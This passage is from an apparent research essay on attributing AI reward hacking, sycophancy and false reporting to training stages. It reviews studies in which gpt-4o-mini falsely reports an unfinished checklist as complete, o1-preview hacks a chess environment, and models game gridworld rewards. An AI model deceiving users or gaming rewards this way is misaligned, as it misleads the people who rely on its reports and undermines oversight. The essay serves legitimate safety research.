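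1. Name the exact checkpoint that the experimenters tested.
2. List every training stage that produced it, with the origin of the data for each stage.
3. For each reward or preference label, record who or what computed it, what that grader could see, whether it checked the result, and on which tasks.
4. Assign the checkpoint to a class.
5. Word the claim no more strongly than the class allows.

### Filling in the record

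A product name is often too vague for step 1. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new post-training. A study that identifies its model only as "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" could therefore have used any of several models. The names of open models can be ambiguous too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) lists both Olmo 3 Think 32B and a 3.1 version, which is the same model after further training on verifiable rewards.

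The list in step 2 has to trace the weights back to the base model, because a chat model may start from a checkpoint that its developer had tuned for something else, as Olmo 3 Instruct did. The list should mark missing information as "unknown". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used Olmo 3 Instruct to study the effect of each stage, instead of Qwen 3 Instruct, for which neither the data mixture nor the checkpoints after fine-tuning were available.

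Step 3 takes the most work, but knowing the name of a training stage isn't enough to skip it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model on separate parts of the DPO data. Pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophancy than pairs that simply used a large model's response as the preferred one and a small model's as the rejected one. A record that listed only "DPO" would miss this difference.

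According to OpenAI's post on GPT-4o, the company fine-tuned the model on responses written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These took into account factors including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The post doesn't explain whether a program, a person or another model judged correctness, so the record should list that grader as unknown. The post also covers the versions in ChatGPT, not the dated versions that researchers usually test through OpenAI's API. It therefore doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the dated versions, but it makes it risky to assume that OpenAI used only human preferences as the reward.

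### Six classes and what each allows

A checkpoint's class depends on the training stage that came closest to checking results, even if that stage was short. For example, a model with years of training on human ratings and one brief stage of verifiable rewards belongs in the verifiable-rewards class. "Undisclosed" is for models whose missing information could change their class.

| Class | Training history | Permitted sentence | Overstated sentence |
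|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only | "The model did this without any tuning on instructions, preferences or results." | "The model invented this behaviour." |
| Fine-tuned on human demonstrations | People wrote the responses, and nobody selected them by result | "The model did this although no response of its own had ever earned a reward." | "Nothing in its training could have taught it this." |
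| Preference-tuned only | Raters, or a reward model fitted to their choices, supplied the signal without a systematic check of results | "The model did this without a reward for passing a check of the task result." | "Nothing had rewarded the model for seeming to succeed." |
| Outcome-filtered or distilled data | Checks of results selected some training data, or another model wrote it | "The model did this without verifiable rewards of its own, but checks or other models shaped its data." | "The model had no outcome-based training." |
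| Verifiable-reward RL | A program's check set some of the rewards | "A model trained partly on checked results did this on a task the experimenters had not trained it on." | "Verifiable rewards caused this." |
| Undisclosed | Missing information could change the class | "The released model did this without further training by the experimenters." | "The model had only had RLHF." |

InstructGPT belongs in the third class, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in the fourth, DeepSeek-V3 in the fifth and GPT-4o in the last. The overstated sentences may be true of a particular model, but we can't tell that from its class alone. For example, raters may have rewarded only honest reports, but we would have to examine their choices to know.

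Some training histories are borderline. Pretraining web pages may happen to contain answers from chat models. The record should mention this, but the model can stay in the first class unless its developer added such text deliberately. Cases where raters ran tests are harder to classify. If the developer required raters to run tests before choosing, the test results determined which responses were preferred, so the pairs count as outcome-filtered data. If a few raters ran tests on their own initiative, "preference-tuned only" is still a fair label, with a note about the checks.

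The fourth class is broad enough to cover both a model that learned from a few hundred poems by another chatbot and one that learned from 150,000 pairs of passed and failed answers. The first model's history may hardly matter to a study of cheating, but the class only limits how a claim is worded. The record still shows how much data there was and what it covered.

Small amounts of data can also have large effects. Besides their prompting experiments, McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at gaming a series of tasks. In one run, the model had already trained on two earlier tasks and falsely reported a checklist as complete in 1.07% of trials. After fine-tuning on 19 successful examples from a nearly identical task, it did so in 84.66%. This was a single run, and ordinary filtered data would probably have a much weaker effect, since every example here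 involved gaming. But a developer could easily leave 19 examples out of a training summary.

### Controls for four explanations

When a prompted model cheats, the behaviour may come from preference tuning, outcome signals, imitation of human text, or a misunderstanding of the task. Classifying the model's training history can rule out some of these causes at most, and distinguishing between the rest requires an experiment.

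| Explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Test checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning | The cheating rate rises |
| Outcome signals | Test checkpoints from before and after the verifiable stage, or repeat fine-tuning without the filtered examples | The rate rises with the stage, or falls without the examples |
| Imitation of human text | Test the base model, or pretrain models with and without the relevant text | The base model already cheats, or the rate depends on the text |
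| Misunderstood task | State the goal and the forbidden methods in the prompt | The behaviour largely disappears |

Changing the pretraining text is the most expensive of these controls, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows it is possible. The researchers varied the discussion of AI in the pretraining data, then applied Olmo 3's fine-tuning and DPO stages but left out verifiable rewards. Because the later stages were the same, differences between the resulting models can be traced to the pretraining text. The models still belong in the fourth class, since Olmo 3's tuning data includes output from other models.

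The explanations can also combine. A model can pick up a tendency by imitating examples, and a later reward can bring it out, as the arithmetic-puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues showed. A rise after one stage therefore doesn't prove that the stage would have had the same effect on a model with a different training history.

### A checklist and a low score

McKee-Reid and colleagues give the exact names of their checkpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. Both belong in the undisclosed class. The paper describes them as trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, and cites earlier OpenAI and Anthropic publications on preference tuning. Those publications describe other models, so they don't document how these two were trained.

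In the main task, a user asks the model whether the team completed every item on a checklist before launching an expensive training run. Some items, which were the model's own responsibility, are unfinished. The user is too busy to check and would be upset to learn that something was missing. The model must write "True" or "False" to a file. "True" gets a reward of 1 and "False" gets −1, so the honest answer always gets the low score. After a low score, the model reflects on how to do better and tries again.

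The paper's introduction describes gaming as editing the checklist, but its appendix bases the reward on the claim of completion and tracks edits to the checklist separately. The reported rates therefore count false claims of completion, whether or not the model also edited the checklist. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of fake success.

In 10,240 single-attempt trials, gpt-4o-mini never made a false report, but it did so in 2% of attempt sequences with reflection. Extra chances alone can't explain the difference. The single-attempt rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, and ten independent attempts at that rate would produce a false report in only about 0.3% of sequences. The low scores, the reflection or both must have changed the model's behavior.

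Whatever OpenAI did in training, the released models could learn to report unfinished work as finished from feedback in the prompt, without any change to their weights. A test with one attempt per task would have missed this almost entirely. The abstract for the NeurIPS workshop version makes the claim only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and, like the full paper, rules out only training on a curriculum of tasks. That wording stays within what can be said about a model whose training is undisclosed, but "Models trained only on human preferences learn to lie" would not.

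All four explanations remain open. The system prompt says that the model is in RLHF training and that a learned preference model computes its reward, so a model that had learned from preference tuning to please such a grader might try to please this one. Outcome signals could have taught it to change strategy after a failure. It may have imitated its pretraining text, which surely included examples of people signing off on work they hadn't done. It may also have misunderstood the task. The system prompt says honesty will score highly, but the honest answer then scores −1, so a model could infer that its answer had been wrong or that the user wanted something else. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that their models often weren't coherently deceptive, and that some tried to finish the remaining items even though the prompt had said it was too late.

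One of the paper's transcripts comes from a copy of gpt-4o-mini that the researchers had already fine-tuned on successful examples from two gameable tasks. In it, the model reports honestly, gets a low score, plans to deceive the user and then does so. Because of the fine-tuning, the transcript doesn't settle the last point, and quoting it as a merely prompted result would misrepresent the experiment.

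The most useful control would keep the repeated attempts and the reflection but vary the score. Some sequences would show no score, and others would give the honest answer a high score. If false reports appeared only when honesty scored badly, the model would be following the feedback. If they also appeared without a score, the invitation to try again would be enough to produce them. Neither result would show where the tendency came from, so the researchers would also have to repeat the task on an open model's checkpoints.

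*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested five checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by giving each a record of a game move that had just failed and measuring whether it became less likely to repeat the move. The base model instead became about 1.7 times as likely per token to repeat it, mostly because it copied text from the prompt. DPO removed most of this effect, while training with verifiable rewards changed it very little. So a model's response to failure can depend heavily on preference tuning. The study makes no general claim about DPO, because results from one small model aren't enough to tell whether the method or its particular preference data was responsible. Researchers who trace cheating through a single model's checkpoints should be equally careful about generalizing.

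### A game that the models could not win

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. According to Time, which reported the results before publication, they ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game environment in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek-R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try without a hint from the researchers.

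Even the exact checkpoint is hard to identify here. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told Time to treat the rates as approximate because developers can change a model without telling its users. The team had measured higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests, but excluded those results from the study after the rates fell. OpenAI may have tightened the model's safeguards. If so, "o1-preview" referred to at least two systems during the project.

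R1 is the only model whose place among the six classes is well documented. It was trained with verifiable rewards. OpenAI has described reinforcement learning for its reasoning models, but not every reward it used. The training histories of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are undisclosed. The study is a poor example of cheating without outcome-based training, because the two models that tried to cheat unprompted were, according to Time, among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

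The study shows that an instruction to win was enough to make two released models try to hack a game, however they were trained. It is much weaker evidence about why the others didn't. Both models that tried were among the five reasoning models in the group of seven. If reasoning training made no difference, two models picked at random from the seven would both be reasoning models 48% of the time (10 of 21 possible pairs). o1 and o3-mini never cheated in this setting despite extensive reinforcement learning, perhaps because of later safeguards.

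GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after prompting, but this doesn't show that preference tuning had kept them honest. They may have been less able to find the exploit. According to The Decoder, Llama 3.3, Qwen and o1-mini couldn't form a coherent chess strategy, so their failure to cheat is weak evidence that they were unwilling to.

Press accounts also differ on what made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheat. Time mentions hints, *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) says they cheated "when prompted", and The Decoder reports that the researchers specifically suggested cheating. Telling a model that normal play won't work leaves it to look for an alternative, whereas suggesting a hack is close to an instruction, and a model that complies might only be doing what the user seems to want.

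A misunderstood task could also explain the unprompted attempts. López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, considers it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then say it cheated when it solves the task with the moves available to it. On this view, the researchers had asked for a win and had not ruled out any way of getting one.

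One trial provides some evidence against this reading. In it, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", so it evidently distinguished a fair win from an unfair one. But the sentence also fits Bergstrom's interpretation, because the model treated the wording of the instruction as permission. Such notes are also a poor basis for comparing models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that models with reasoning training more often mention task features relevant to gaming, but couldn't tell whether these models think about them more or just write down more of their thinking.

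A direct test would add "win using only legal chess moves" to the prompt. If the attempts stopped, the original instruction had been too loose. If they continued, the model would be breaking a stated rule, which López agrees would be an alignment problem. To separate ability from willingness, researchers could give every model the same series of prompts, ranging from no hint to an explicit suggestion, and record how strong a hint each one needs. If a model fails even with the explicit suggestion, we can't infer anything about its willingness.

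DeepSeek's open-weight models would be more useful than OpenAI's for studying the effect of training, because nobody can change the weights during a study. Researchers could compare V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 on the same game. A base model may not be able to operate the game at all, so they might first have to give it examples of valid moves in the required format.

### Gridworlds without instructions

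In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games, into text. Some of these games keep two scores, an observed reward that the player receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. They tested four models without training them, over 100 episodes per game, and concluded that specification gaming appears in models without any task-specific training.

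In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalized square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but can collect reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry plants look watered.

| Model | Absent Supervisor (observed / hidden) | Boat Race (observed / hidden) | Tomato Watering (observed / hidden) |
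|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao themselves warn that proprietary training recipes for such models typically include reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, "making it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimization". Under the procedure, all four models count as undisclosed. "Without any task-specific training" is a fair description as long as it isn't shortened to "without reward training".

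A more serious problem is that the models weren't told what to do. To avoid giving the games away, Çağatan and Zhao described only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. Their prompts include no goal or reward, and the history shown to the model lists past grids and moves but no scores. The model can't deliberately pursue a reward it hasn't been told about and can't see, so it can only guess the aim from the layout.

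The results for Absent Supervisor fit such a guess. According to the paper, all four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that takes the short path either way will automatically score worse on the hidden measure, because only that measure penalizes the shortcut in unsupervised episodes. The gap between the two scores was also similar for all four models, from 13.5 to 17.1 points, although their total scores differed widely. To show that a model exploits the lack of supervision, researchers would have to find that it takes the shortcut more often when the supervisor is absent.

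In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping between two cells, which resembles a classic exploit, but poor play explains this at least as well as gaming does. Its observed reward was only 9.4, compared with 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, and its hidden reward was also lower. Tomato Watering is better evidence of gaming, since GPT-5-mini had the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden one, although the prompt never mentioned that the tomatoes needed water.

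Çağatan and Zhao tested the misunderstanding explanation by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, compared with 48.42 for the Thinking model, which received no goal. They conclude that the gap between the models is not primarily a matter of how they specified the task. But the added goal closed

$$\frac{21.96-(-9.06)}{48.42-(-9.06)} \approx 54\%$$

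of that gap, so it accounts for about half of the difference in this game. The rest could reflect weaker spatial reasoning as easily as a tendency to cheat.

Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had collected it. Çağatan and Zhao rightly call this safety accidental. Some of the unsafe behaviour could be accidental for the same reason.

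The experiment shows that capable models, whatever their training histories, can get high observed scores and low hidden scores when they have to guess the task. That is a useful warning to anyone who deploys an agent with vague instructions. The experiment doesn't show that the models were trying to game anything, and it can't establish whether their behaviour came from preference tuning, outcome signals or imitation.

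The second half of the paper gives stronger evidence about cause. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Beforehand, the models scored near the bottom in every game tested and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's observed reward in Boat Race was about 22, while its hidden reward was near 0, because it had learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile. Since the researchers ran the training themselves and tested the same models before and after, they can attribute this change to the new reward, even though they don't know everything Alibaba had done earlier.

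The paper goes too far in calling the starting models "base (pre-RL)" and concluding that the gap was not inherited. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5, so an accurate label would be "before our training." The low starting scores are also ambiguous, because a model that can barely move around the grid has little opportunity to exploit it. The first test could therefore have missed an existing tendency.

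A cleaner version would state the goal and the forbidden shortcuts, confirm that the model can finish the game without them, and then measure how often it takes a shortcut that scores higher. Researchers could run this on every public checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct before doing any further training. If the fine-tuned checkpoint could state the rules correctly and still took the shortcut, neither a misunderstanding nor Olmo's later training with DPO and verifiable rewards could explain the result, though its distilled fine-tuning data still could.
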